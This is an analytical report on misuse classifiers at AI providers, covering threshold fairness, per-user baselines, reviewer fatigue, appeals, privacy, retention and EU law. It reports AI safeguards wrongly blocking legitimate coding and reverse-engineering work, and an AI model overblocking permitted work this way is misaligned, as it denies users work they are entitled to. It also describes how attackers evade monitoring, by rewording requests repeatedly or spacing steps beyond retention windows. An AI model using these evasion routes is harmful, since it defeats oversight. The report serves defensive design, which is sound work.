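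They tested this on records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, a single cutoff would have detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white ones. Equalising those rates required different cutoffs by race, which they estimated would have increased violent crime by released defendants by 7%. Such gaps can appear even when two groups have the same average risk, because one may have more members with a high estimated risk.

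In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue for equal error rates instead. In their lending example, people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever group they belong to. The equivalent here is that honest users in every group should have the same chance of avoiding a flag. A stricter version, equalised odds, also requires equal hit rates. Hardt and colleagues argue that equal error rates shift the burden of a weak classifier from the group it misjudges more often to the decision-maker, who can respond by building a better one.

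In the earlier example, the two principles nearly agree about false flags on security workers. A single cutoff on probability gave the penetration tester a false-flag rate of 1.1%, close to the 1.2% for other users. But it caught only 22% of the tester's misuse, compared with 77% of everyone else's. To equalise both error rates at 1.2% false flags, the provider would have to reduce the share of other users' misuse it catches from 77% to 22%. That would make no one safer unless it pushed the provider to improve the classifier for security work.

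Biologists get a lower threshold because missed misuse in biology could do more harm. If that harm is 100 times as bad as in the earlier example, with the same base rate and a sensitivity of 3, the best threshold falls from 2.27 to 0.73. The classifier then flags 23% of harmless biology sessions instead of 1.2%. Requiring equal false-flag rates would prevent this, but it would reduce the hit rate from 99% to 77%. A biologist could fairly object that the public gets the protection while biologists bear the burden of the false flags. That is a good reason to make the consequence of a flag mild and to offer verification, but a poor reason to accept more missed attacks.

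New users have no record, and their group may have a higher base rate if banned misusers keep opening accounts. In the earlier example with two groups, suppose the riskier million sessions all came from new users. A single probability cutoff would flag 6.3% of their harmless sessions and 0.12% of other people's. Equalizing the false-flag rates would mean returning to the common score threshold, which catches 121 fewer cases of misuse and produces about 43,000 more false flags. That would help newcomers but leave almost everyone else worse off. Unlike race, being new is a short-lived status, so the unequal burden is easier to defend if the provider updates its estimate as harmless sessions accumulate.

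The single cutoff is the better rule for setting thresholds, mainly because missed misuse harms third parties, but it is fair only if the provider uses the information it could reasonably get. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that a decision-maker can favour one group by ignoring the differences among its members and treating them all as average, even though the scores are accurate on average. A provider could do similar harm by accident. If only accredited firms can prove what they do, an honest freelancer gets the average probability for unverified users, however good the freelancer's evidence is.

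Equal false-flag rates are still a useful check, because a large gap shows where the classifier or the verification process needs work. A provider can estimate these rates fairly well from reviewed flags, since almost all sessions are harmless. It can't check equal hit rates without knowing how much misuse the classifier missed. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can misstate true performance, which can also lead to wrong judgements about whether a fairer alternative exists.

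### Which parts of the driver method survive

Most of the statistical methods still apply, including the return to population figures when a user's history becomes unreliable. The reason Rakhshan and colleagues gave for personalising also applies: a common threshold gives some people far more false alarms than others.

The car warning system's fixed miss rate does not carry over to misuse classifiers, which have to use a fixed false-flag rate instead. Thresholds can still update automatically, but only with a limit on how far they relax, an expiry date, and a randomly chosen comparison group that stays on the ordinary threshold. For the gravest harms, a clean record should not raise a user's threshold at all. A user's preference for more or fewer warnings should not affect the threshold. A check on single requests also needs a second check that combines evidence across sessions.

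## What false flags do to reviewers' and users' trust

Reviewers see flags on many accounts and gradually learn what share are true. Honest users see only the flags on their own work, which are all false no matter how accurate the classifier is overall. If a provider doubled the share of true flags by catching more misuse, reviewers would have more reason to act on a flag, but honest users would notice no difference.

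Reviewers and users also lose trust in different ways. Reviewers can start dismissing flags too readily, a loss of compliance like the one in the alarm experiments. Compliance doesn't apply to flagged users, because the alarm is about them. Their distrust should show up as appeals and complaints, reluctance to ask permitted questions, attempts to get around the classifier, or a move to another provider.

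### Predictions for reviewers

Alarm research applies almost directly to reviewers, and its best-supported finding is that people act less on alarms that are often false. Reviewers would therefore be expected to uphold a smaller share of true flags as false flags make up more of their queue. A provider could test this by adding cases with known answers to the queue and varying the proportion of false flags while keeping the total number of flags per day constant. If reviewers caught the planted misuse equally often regardless of that proportion, the prediction would be wrong.

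A reviewer who knows that most flags are false should demand stronger evidence, so upholding fewer flags is not in itself a sign of fatigue. The reviewer in the earlier example upheld 90% of true flags and 5% of false ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.9. If that reviewer later upholds 70% of true flags and 0.8% of false ones, sensitivity is the same and the reviewer has only become stricter. If the reviewer instead upholds 70% of true flags and still upholds 5% of false ones, sensitivity has fallen to about 2.2, which suggests less careful checking.

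Repeated false flags on one account could do more damage than the same number spread over many accounts. A reviewer who has cleared twenty flags on a malware analyst will probably clear the next one quickly, much as a nurse may assume that another alarm from a restless child means a loose sensor. The reviewer will usually be right, but not if someone has stolen the account. Reviewers should therefore miss more planted cases of misuse on accounts they have often cleared than on other accounts. If this prediction holds, a per-user threshold would remove the flags that reviewers already dismiss fastest, so it would reduce their review time by a smaller percentage than it reduces the number of flags.

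Personal thresholds should also reduce reviewers' workload more than they improve reviewers' trust. In the earlier example with users whose ordinary scores differ, personal thresholds cut the false-alarm rate across all users from 0.8% to 0.1% and left the hit rate almost unchanged. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the share of flags that are true rises from about 1 in 170 to 1 in 23. Reviewers would read about an eighth as many flags, but nearly all would still be false. The provider could test whether the higher share matters by giving one group of reviewers the flags from personal thresholds and a second group the same number of flags drawn at random from the old queue. If the first group caught clearly more of the planted cases, trust would have improved more than predicted here.

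### Evidence from security analysts

The closest well-studied job to reviewing misuse flags is that of security operations centre analysts, who monitor an organisation's networks and sort through alarms from automated tools. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 of these analysts. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. Five agreed that the tools frequently miss real events, six disagreed and nine were neutral. This difference is to be expected, because analysts see every false alarm but only a few of the misses.

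Twelve of the 20 participants found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. Eleven said they sometimes relied on experience and intuition instead of alerts to detect attacks, which could mean they had become less willing to act on alerts or could simply reflect skill. These are the opinions of a small group whom the researchers reached through senior managers, so the figures do not measure how often alarms are false.

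The researchers then interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres, who attributed most false positives to what they called benign triggers. These are alarms that correctly detect something, such as an outdated version of a program, that the organisation has a legitimate reason for. The analysts used "false alarm" only for an alarm with no security event behind it. Lees and Lee drew a similar line between unnecessary and false collision warnings, and found that only the false ones reduced drivers' trust. A flag on a penetration tester's exploit resembles a benign trigger, because the classifier has correctly recognised an exploit. If the comparison with drivers holds, reviewers should keep more confidence in a classifier that mostly makes this kind of error than in one that flags spreadsheets.

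The distinction may also explain a disagreement in the research. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), an interview study of security operations centres, found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. Analysts who don't count benign triggers as false positives could honestly say this even if they spent much of the day checking them. Alahmadi and colleagues found that checking alarms is tedious whatever their cause and can lead to burnout and desensitisation. Some centres also judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals. An AI provider that measured its reviewers this way would find it hard to tell whether they were dismissing flags quickly because of fatigue or because they were responding reasonably to the incentive.

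The US retailer Target was breached in 2013 even though its malware detector had raised an alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that the company had installed the $1.6 million detector a few months earlier. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to their colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. Target's staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. The researchers think the team may have been sceptical of the new tool, and they say most centres avoid automatic responses because false positives have made them distrustful. One breach can't establish that false alarms were to blame, but the disabled feature suggests that people who doubt an alarm may also limit what the machine can do without them.

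Vendors report more dramatic numbers. Cybersecurity Insiders' *Restoring SOC Team Confidence Amid Waves of False Positives* (2025) cites a survey in which 62% of alerts went ignored and 71% of teams feared missing a real attack. Vectra AI, the security company that ran the survey, sells detection tools that it says reduce the problem. The article also attributes the ignored alerts to limited capacity, so even if the 62% figure is accurate, it reflects overload more than distrust.

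In a small field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 full-time analysts to judge whether six cases were real security problems and explain why. The cases were built from real alarms at the analysts' own security operations centre. The analysts were right in 83% of their decisions, but at least four of the six cases had an innocent cause, such as an unstable wireless connection, so someone who dismissed every case would have scored at least 67%. Only 39% of the explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain an alarm correctly.

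If reviewers at an AI company are like these analysts, they will often make the right decision but give the wrong reason for it. That matters to anyone who wants providers to tell users why they were flagged. A study of twelve people at one centre can't establish that reviewers will do the same, and the cause of a flag may be easier to identify in a conversation than in thousands of network events.

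One of the six cases also suggests an alternative to personal thresholds. A server had set off 15 alerts by scanning the company's network. Moosmann and colleagues classed the case as trivial for an analyst who knew that scanning was this server's job, and as worth investigating for one who didn't. A provider could similarly leave a malware analyst's threshold alone and show the reviewer the analyst's verified role beside each flag. The reviewer would clear most flags faster, and the provider would still have a chance to notice a stolen account. The information would have to be brief. *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), a study of explanations for alerts raised by AI, stresses that analysts under time pressure need explanations they can absorb quickly. Showing the role wouldn't help the user if the classifier blocks the request before a reviewer sees it.

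### Predictions for flagged users

Presumably, users who receive false flags will leave more often than similar users who don't. A provider could test this by comparing honest users whose sessions scored just above the threshold with those whose sessions scored just below. The two groups would differ little apart from the flag, so it would probably explain any difference in how many were still active three months later. If the same share of each group stayed, false flags would not be driving users away, even if users complained about them on forums.

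Self-censorship is harder to observe because it consists of requests that users decide not to make. If a false flag makes a user cautious, they should ask fewer permitted questions on the flagged subject but about as many on other subjects. Fewer questions on all subjects would suggest that the user was losing interest in the product, and no drop on any subject would be evidence against self-censorship.

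Honest users may also try to get around a block by rewording a request, splitting it into smaller steps or opening another account. Misusers do the same things, so one false flag could lead to more. This prediction would be wrong if honest users just above the threshold later received no more flags than those just below it.

Finally, a severe consequence should damage trust more than a frequent mild one. When a provider wrongly suspends an account, the user loses their projects and history as well as an answer. If users who received weaker answers twenty times were as likely to leave as users who lost their accounts once, the number of flags would matter more than this prediction implies.

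Public evidence on these predictions consists mostly of complaints. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *False positives and third-party abuse in ChatGPT/Codex enforcement*, describes the kind of caution one would expect. The poster reports using the products carefully, and describes legitimate users who avoid changing devices or inviting colleagues because they fear a mistaken restriction could make them lose years of work. The poster wants OpenAI to judge accounts by long-term habits, such as returning to the same projects and pausing to read, which is close to asking for a personal baseline. But these habits are meant to distinguish real customers from resold accounts, and they reveal little about whether a request is harmful. The post is also one user's account, so it doesn't show how many others feel this way or how often flags are wrong.

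### What appeals can measure

The ban and appeal counts in the first two rows come from Anthropic's reports of February and August 2025. In the third row, the number of bans comes from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the number of appeals is Anthropic's figure as quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign for better appeals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
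|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |

Few appeals succeed. Anthropic overturned about 1,500 bans in the first period (4.2% of appeals) and 1,700 in the last (3.3%). The share of bans that are mistaken may be higher than the roughly one in a thousand that were overturned, because some users who lose an account unfairly never appeal and Anthropic may reject appeals it should accept. The figures also include bans that aren't for misuse in the sense used here, such as those for accounts created from an unsupported country.

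Between the first two periods, bans fell by more than a third while appeals hardly changed. One possible reason is that many banned accounts belong to people who hold large numbers of accounts and don't appeal each ban. If so, appeals are a better guide than bans to what happens to real customers. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. If this explanation is right, appeals should have risen much less than eightfold.

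A falling appeal rate can also mean that users have stopped appealing because they think nobody reads their appeals. An independent reviewer could check a random sample of rejected appeals and uncontested bans to estimate how many of those decisions were wrong. That would show whether the process is fair or just discourages people from appealing, which the published totals can't show.

### Over-flagging in 2026

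In February, some Codex users discovered for themselves that OpenAI was rerouting them to a weaker model. In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying user says Codex suddenly became slower and felt different on 12 February. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. The user later reported that the problem had returned even though OpenAI had verified the account. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a forum discussion, another user complains of "false triggers" and quotes OpenAI's plan to add notifications about rerouting. OpenAI had therefore begun rerouting people before every version of Codex had these notifications.

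In its documentation, OpenAI expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and acknowledged that they might flag work unrelated to security. It did not say how many users were wrongly flagged. A personal threshold could have helped developers whose ordinary work scores high, because a busy developer can complete the ten sessions used in the earlier example in a few days. It would not have helped if a fault in the system raised the flags, as some users believed, and it would not have told users which model was answering.

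Anthropic faced a similar objection in June over hidden safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with building advanced language models. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and launch with very few false positives, whereas users can probe visible ones for weaknesses. It called its decision to hide them "the wrong tradeoff" and made them visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives because of the company's work on the classifiers. Anthropic accepted a risk of more false flags in exchange for openness. Because the decision followed public criticism, it may reflect what the loudest critics wanted rather than what most users would choose. The complaint was about concealment, so personal thresholds have no bearing on it.

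Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). The Register counted more than 30 complaints that month about blocks on apparently harmless content, all on the public issue tracker for Anthropic's coding agent, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. Complaints had risen sharply since October 2025. Users reported blocks on prompts in Russian and on cybersecurity course material, and some said their approved exemptions were not applied when they used the API. Thirty complaints is a small number for a popular product, some may date from before the release, and a growing user base would produce more complaints even if the rate of false flags stayed constant.

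Reports from users of the code editor Cursor are more informative about the cause. In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy*, a developer reports working on an internal project with Opus 4.6 for weeks, then having every action blocked under the new model. In a reply in *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, someone who appears to be on Cursor's staff describes the new filters as noticeably stricter and reports many false positives on legitimate code. Since the project had not changed, a change in the safeguards probably caused the blocks.

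Personal thresholds would have done little to prevent this. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a new classifier adds 1 to every score. The false-flag rate rises from 0.1% to 1.8% for everyone with a personal threshold, however long their history, because every baseline was calculated from the old classifier's scores. The provider could avoid this by running the new classifier on old sessions before launch and recalculating all the averages, but it would also learn from that test that the common threshold needed to change. The API users with approved exemptions had a different problem. They already had something like a personal setting, but they said the system failed to apply it.

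The chat platform Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts between May and July. The mistakes are relevant here, although they involve content moderation on a social platform rather than monitoring of an AI model. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* cites a statement by Discord's chief technology officer that about 200 users lost their accounts over grid-like images, such as chessboards, and about 8,000 more over other harmless images. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* reports Discord's explanation that a bug turned temporary upload limits into bans and prevented the system from restoring accounts it had cleared. OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users*, an AI-generated summary, adds that the images bypassed human review.

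Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, according to Windows Central, so the bans affected about one user in 24,000. That is an excellent false-alarm rate by the usual measure, yet Discord had to apologise publicly. The severity of the penalty and the delay caused most of the harm. A higher threshold for people who often post game images might have prevented a few of the original flags, but it would not have fixed the bug that turned flags into bans or the one that kept cleared users out. The controversy began when a user posted about the bans, which suggests that complaints can reveal errors a company's own monitoring has missed.

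Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse by the user or for unauthorised behaviour by the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that this could slow, pause or stop tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to security. A task running through the API would simply stop. The warning makes a false flag less surprising, though it included no estimate of how many to expect. A personal threshold could reduce the flags for suspected misuse. It would be less suitable for flags on the model's own behaviour, because those depend on what the model did and what the user had authorised, not on how the user's sessions usually score.

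In the autumn, people began using AI agents with a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything to take apart the software in their own televisions and other devices. Koebler (2026) reports in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that Claude refused to decompile programs (turn finished software back into readable code) for some of them, while OpenAI warned, restricted or banned others. An OpenAI engineer replied that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that Codex users were free to reverse engineer. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, an article on a VPN review site, dates the first reported ban to 12 October and the engineer's reply to 26 October. One user who had worked on Samsung televisions said the ban had cost about $500.

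A personal threshold could have made this worse. Many of these users had probably never reverse engineered anything before, so their past sessions would have been a poor guide. If harmless sessions of this kind score like the malware analyst's, the common threshold would flag 5.6% of them. The accountant in the earlier example has a lower personal threshold, which would flag 28% of the accountant's sessions with the television. A threshold for the type of task would have worked better, provided the classifier could tell a person's own device from someone else's.

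This episode also contains the clearest evidence that people leave. Matt Brown, a penetration tester quoted in the VPN site's article, is buying hardware to run openly available models himself because the big companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". Brown objects to unpredictability, which a lower average rate of false flags would not fix. The closure of Decomp.wtf, a game-decompiling project that Koebler also mentions, is not evidence about safeguards, because the project's author attributes it to objections from other decompilers.

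If half the honest specialists in a field left and the misusers stayed, the base rate of misuse among the remaining users would roughly double. By the rule for the best threshold, the provider should then lower its threshold for that field, which would produce more false flags for the honest users who stayed and might drive out more of them. Nobody has shown that this is happening, and misusers may be just as likely to leave for unmonitored models.

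### Fewer flags, clearer reasons or faster correction

For most users, correcting false flags faster would probably increase trust the most. If every false flag locked a user out for seven days, the length of OpenAI's temporary API restrictions, a user with 1,000 sessions a year and a false-flag rate of 0.1% would lose about a week a year on average. Halving the number of false flags would save three and a half days, while correcting each one within an hour would save almost the whole week.

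The malware analyst in the earlier example has a false-flag rate of 5.6% under the common threshold and would be locked out for about half the year. A personal threshold based on ten sessions would reduce the rate to 0.2%, or about two lockouts and 14 lost days a year. If the common threshold stayed but reviewers corrected each false flag within an hour, the analyst would lose only about 56 hours, but would have to appeal 56 times a year and might reasonably give up. Personal thresholds and fast correction therefore work best together, because the thresholds remove most of the appeals from the few people who generate them constantly, which gives reviewers time to answer everyone else quickly.

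These figures measure lost time, which is only one influence on trust. Fast correction also matters because it works whatever caused the error, including a bug, a new classifier or a fault in the threshold. In the Discord case, correction had also failed, so a provider should check regularly that accounts it has cleared regain access. While users wait, Anthropic limits one kind of harm by letting people banned for breaking its usage policy export their data without contacting the company.

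Some flagged users ask first for clearer reasons. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer describes using Codex to build a tool that exported account records from the developer's own system. About a day later, the developer received a warning for cyber abuse and appealed. OpenAI upheld the warning without identifying the request or the rule involved. The developer asks OpenAI to identify the conversation, the policy section and, briefly, the behaviour that triggered the warning, but doesn't want weaker protection. OpenAI replied that the feedback was useful but gave no timeline.

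A provider could supply the conversation and the policy section automatically, because it needs both to process the flag. Explaining which behaviour mattered is riskier, because the analysts whom Moosmann and colleagues tested often got the cause wrong, and a mistaken explanation would teach an honest user to avoid the wrong thing. A precise explanation would also help an attacker adjust the next attempt. A notice limited to the conversation and the policy section avoids most of both problems, although an attacker would still learn which conversation the classifier caught.

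## The privacy cost of per-person baselines

A personal threshold requires the provider to keep some data about each user after the conversations are gone. The formula in the earlier examples uses only the average score of the user's harmless sessions and the number of those sessions. But the provider would need more data to discount old sessions, notice stolen accounts, correct mistakes and verify roles.

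| Item | Why the provider would keep it | What it reveals without the conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Average score and session count | To set the threshold | How closely the user's work resembles misuse, and how much they use the model |
| Session times | To discount old sessions and notice a new user | Working hours, time zone, holidays |
| Topics | To set thresholds by type of work | Occupation, clients, health or legal worries |
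| Flags | To combine evidence across sessions | What the provider suspected, rightly or wrongly |
| Review outcomes | To correct the baseline after a false flag | That someone read the conversation, and what they concluded |
| Identity documents | To verify a role | Whose record it is |

Even a user's average score reveals something about their work. Anyone who saw the malware analyst's personal threshold of 4.39 could subtract the standard margin of 3.09 and learn that the analyst's average is 1.30, well above most people's. A leak of old flags could do an honest user more harm, because the flagged conversation would no longer exist and nobody could check the accusation against it. Providers may already hold some of this information, since OpenAI says its automated detection analyses users' behaviour as well as their content.

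### Driving data that identifies the driver

A driver's baseline can stay in the car. It is a reaction-time estimate made up of a few numbers, which the car uses to time a warning, and nobody outside the vehicle needs to see it. The provider of a hosted model runs the classifier on its own computers, partly because a user could tamper with a copy, so the user's baseline is normally stored there too. The provider can then use it against the user. Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations may lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account, which often includes their email.

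Records of ordinary behaviour can also identify people. Enev, Takakuwa and colleagues (2016), in *Automobile Driver Fingerprinting*, had 15 people drive the same 2009 sedan around a parking lot and then along a 50-mile loop through the Seattle area. They logged 16 sensors whose readings the car already broadcasts on its internal network, trained classifiers on 90% of each person's driving, and tested them on the rest. The classifiers identified the driver every time, compared with 7% of the time for guessing. Brake pedal data alone gave 100% accuracy with the full training data, and 87% with only the first 15 minutes of open-road driving.

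The brake pedal result matters here because a personalised collision warning records braking. But the task was easier than finding a stranger, because the classifiers chose among 15 known people who had driven the same car on the same route at the same time of day. If a driver's pattern had a 1% chance of matching any other driver's by accident, a search among 15 people would usually find only the right one, while a search among 10,000 would also find about 100 wrong ones. *Mobile IMUs Reveal Driver's Identity From Vehicle Turns* (2017) reported up to 95.3% accuracy in identifying drivers from several turns using only a phone's motion sensors, but with just 12 candidates. A single average reaction time would identify almost nobody, since many drivers share it.

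Car makers and others have reasons to collect the detailed data anyway. *Extracting vehicle sensor signals from CAN logs for driver re-identification* (2019) mentions insurers and fleet managers as likely buyers. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint alleging that General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar had used a misleading enrolment process, collected precise location and driving behaviour data from millions of vehicles, and sold the data without drivers' consent. The FTC noted that such data can be used to set insurance rates.

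The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the allegations. MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026) dates the final order to January 2026, and the FTC left its terms unchanged after public comments. For five years, General Motors may not give drivers' location or behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years it must, with some exceptions, get consent before collecting data from connected vehicles, and it must let US consumers request copies of their data and its deletion. Drivers can choose to send their data directly to an insurer.

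The drivers' data could have stayed in their cars, but the manufacturer collected it once the company had a reason to. Employers, insurers or opposing lawyers could similarly seek out stored misuse baselines, even if the provider built them only to reduce false flags.

### How long providers keep flagged conversations

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs from its API for up to 30 days. These can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and OpenAI may keep them longer to comply with the law or to protect its services or other people. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets separate limits for flagged chats, with up to two years for the chat and up to seven for its classifier scores. *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets the same limits for business customers. In May 2026, Google's *Additional usage policies* set a 55-day retention period for content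 sent through the Gemini API. On its cloud platform, Google may log suspicious prompts to most of its own models for up to 90 days, although customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default.

| Service | Ordinary content | Flagged content | Classifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, or longer to prevent harm | Same as content |
| Anthropic, consumer plans | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if flagged |
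| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if flagged |
| Gemini API | 55 days | 55 days | Not stated |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Not logged for this purpose | Up to 90 days | Not stated |

Anthropic's longest-lasting records of an API user's behaviour are therefore mostly of sessions flagged as suspicious. A baseline needs scores from harmless sessions, and Anthropic gives no period for those in its retention policies. OpenAI's logs could already support a rough baseline. If the malware analyst used the model once a week, 30 days of logs would hold about four sessions, enough to set a personal threshold of about 4.17. That threshold would flag 0.4% of the analyst's harmless sessions, compared with 5.6% under the common threshold.

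A baseline can also reduce the number of private conversations a provider keeps, because fewer are wrongly flagged. At 1,000 sessions a year, the common threshold would flag about 56 of the analyst's harmless conversations, and Anthropic could keep each for two years if it treated every flag as a policy violation. The personal threshold based on ten sessions would flag about two. Across the 10 million harmless sessions from all users in the earlier example, wrongly flagged conversations would fall from about 80,000 to 10,000. Whether that justifies storing an average for every user depends on what else the provider stores with it.

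### Zero data retention and misuse that unfolds slowly

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's responses after answering. For these customers, OpenAI adds checks on individual cybersecurity requests, and a customer may receive an error partway through an answer. OpenAI can still limit one end user's identifier or the whole organisation if suspicious activity crosses certain thresholds, so it must keep some running record of the identifier's behaviour. Its agreement excludes customers' content from the abuse logs but does not require OpenAI to delete every score calculated from that content.

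These agreements also have exceptions for misuse. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep flagged conversations for up to two years even under zero data retention, and the same exception applies to its coding agent. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. Under one version of this, called Safety Retention, OpenAI staff may read content that the classifiers flag.

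Anthropic went further for its strongest models. Since June 2026, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days, including for most customers who previously had zero retention. One reason is that an attacker may reword a request, even hundreds of times, until a version gets through, and checks on single requests would not reveal that pattern. AWS blocks Bedrock accounts set to zero retention from using any model that requires retention.

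Short retention limits what account-level detection can find. Suppose an attacker splits an operation into 12 steps, takes one a week, and makes each look harmless on its own. A 30-day record holds at most five steps, so a rule that needs six linked steps will never raise a flag. A three-month record could hold all 12, along with three months of everybody else's conversations. If 1 in 10,000 sessions is harmful, the provider would store 9,999 harmless sessions for each harmful one. A personal threshold needs much less history than this kind of detection, so a provider could delete conversations quickly and still have usable thresholds.

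The provider could store labels instead of the text, as the *Magnet* system does when it records which components of a known harm each user has obtained. The labels take little space, but they are among the most sensitive data a baseline could contain. They may also omit the detail that would later show a request was innocent.

OpenAI and Anthropic have designed systems that keep conversations under the customer's control. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but not the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this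 with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, analyses a rolling window of traffic in the customer's own cloud storage. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that it entered public beta in November. In the meantime, Anthropic has let eligible customers use its Fable models without retention for internal applications.

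These systems protect the customer's secrets from the provider, but they don't necessarily protect an employee's privacy from the customer. Anthropic explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff decide what to do. A security engineer who is falsely flagged may therefore have to explain it to an employer instead of a stranger at Anthropic. Freelancers and ordinary subscribers, who are least able to prove their profession, can't use these systems and so have the weakest privacy protection.

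Deleting conversations can also make a false flag harder to correct. A customer who appeals a decision under Private Safety Processing has to supply the relevant content, because OpenAI doesn't have it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, lists appeals among the challenges of such designs.

### European law on profiles and suspensions

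The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. A misuse baseline for an identifiable user fits that definition. Profiling requires a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest, which can include preventing abuse. The provider must weigh that interest against the user's, collect no more data than the purpose requires, and delete it once it is no longer needed for that purpose. The regulation sets no fixed retention period, so a provider would have to justify a period such as seven years if a regulator asked. Users can object to profiling based on legitimate interest, and the provider must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Health data has stricter protection, and a list of topics that lets someone infer an illness could count as health data.

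People also have a right not to face a decision that relies solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws, but people can usually still have a person reconsider the decision. Getting one answer from a weaker model is probably too minor to count, but losing an account needed for work may well be significant enough. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the rule might still apply to a provider whose tired reviewers approve nearly every flag.

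Users can ask for a copy of their personal data and how long the provider will keep it. When a decision falls under the automated-decision rule, they can also ask for meaningful information about its logic. The court ruled in 2025 that this means an understandable explanation of how the company used the person's data, and that a regulator or court can settle disputes over trade secrets. A user could therefore reasonably ask for their average score, flags and review outcomes. A provider would have a stronger case for withholding the exact threshold, because knowing it would help a misuser stay below it. Anthropic describes itself as the data processor for its API, meaning that it handles data on its customer's behalf, so an employee of a business customer would normally have to send the request to their employer. The European Commission proposed changes to the rules on automated decisions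 and access requests in November 2025, so some of this could change.

The EU's Digital Services Act adds duties to explain decisions and handle complaints, but only for certain services. A hosting service, which stores information at its users' request, must give reasons when it suspends an account over content that is illegal or breaks its terms. It must state the facts, the rule it applied, whether it used automation and how the user can challenge the decision. An online platform, which also makes users' content public, must accept complaints for at least six months after the decision and may not rely on automation alone to resolve them. Small companies are exempt from these complaint rules.

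These complaint rules fit a social platform such as Discord much better than an AI chatbot, whose conversations are private. It is debatable whether a chatbot provider counts as a hosting service. If it does, it would owe a suspended user a statement of reasons. The developer who received an unexplained warning for cyber abuse from OpenAI would still not be entitled to one, because a warning doesn't restrict anything.

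### Storing less about each person

The provider can update an average without keeping the individual scores:

new average = old average + (new score − old average) / n

where n is the number of sessions, including the new one. Replacing 1/n with a fixed 1/10 after the tenth session makes old sessions fade, and eventually gives about the same precision as averaging the latest 19. AWS already does something similar for Bedrock. In April 2026, AWS described using classifier metrics to find recurring behaviour without storing users' prompts or the models' outputs.

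The main drawback of deleting old sessions is that the provider can't rescore them to correct the baselines when it changes its classifier. It could instead run both classifiers on live traffic for a few weeks and build a second average before switching. The provider should also keep the score of any session a reviewer clears until the time for correcting that decision has passed, because it can't remove the session from the average without that score.

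Deleting a baseline after a month without use would not affect regular users. Someone who returned after a long break would start again from the population average, and the system would need about ten sessions to estimate their baseline well. For most people, avoiding a permanent record would be worth this temporary loss of accuracy.

Coarse tiers hide more about each user. If the provider rounds each user's average to the nearest 0.8, the error is at most 0.4. Assuming the provider estimated the average correctly, a user at the edge of a tier would have a false-flag rate as low as 0.02% or as high as 0.36%, instead of 0.1%. The malware analyst would fall in the tier around 1.6 with about 6% of all users, and a leaked tier would not distinguish the analyst from the others.

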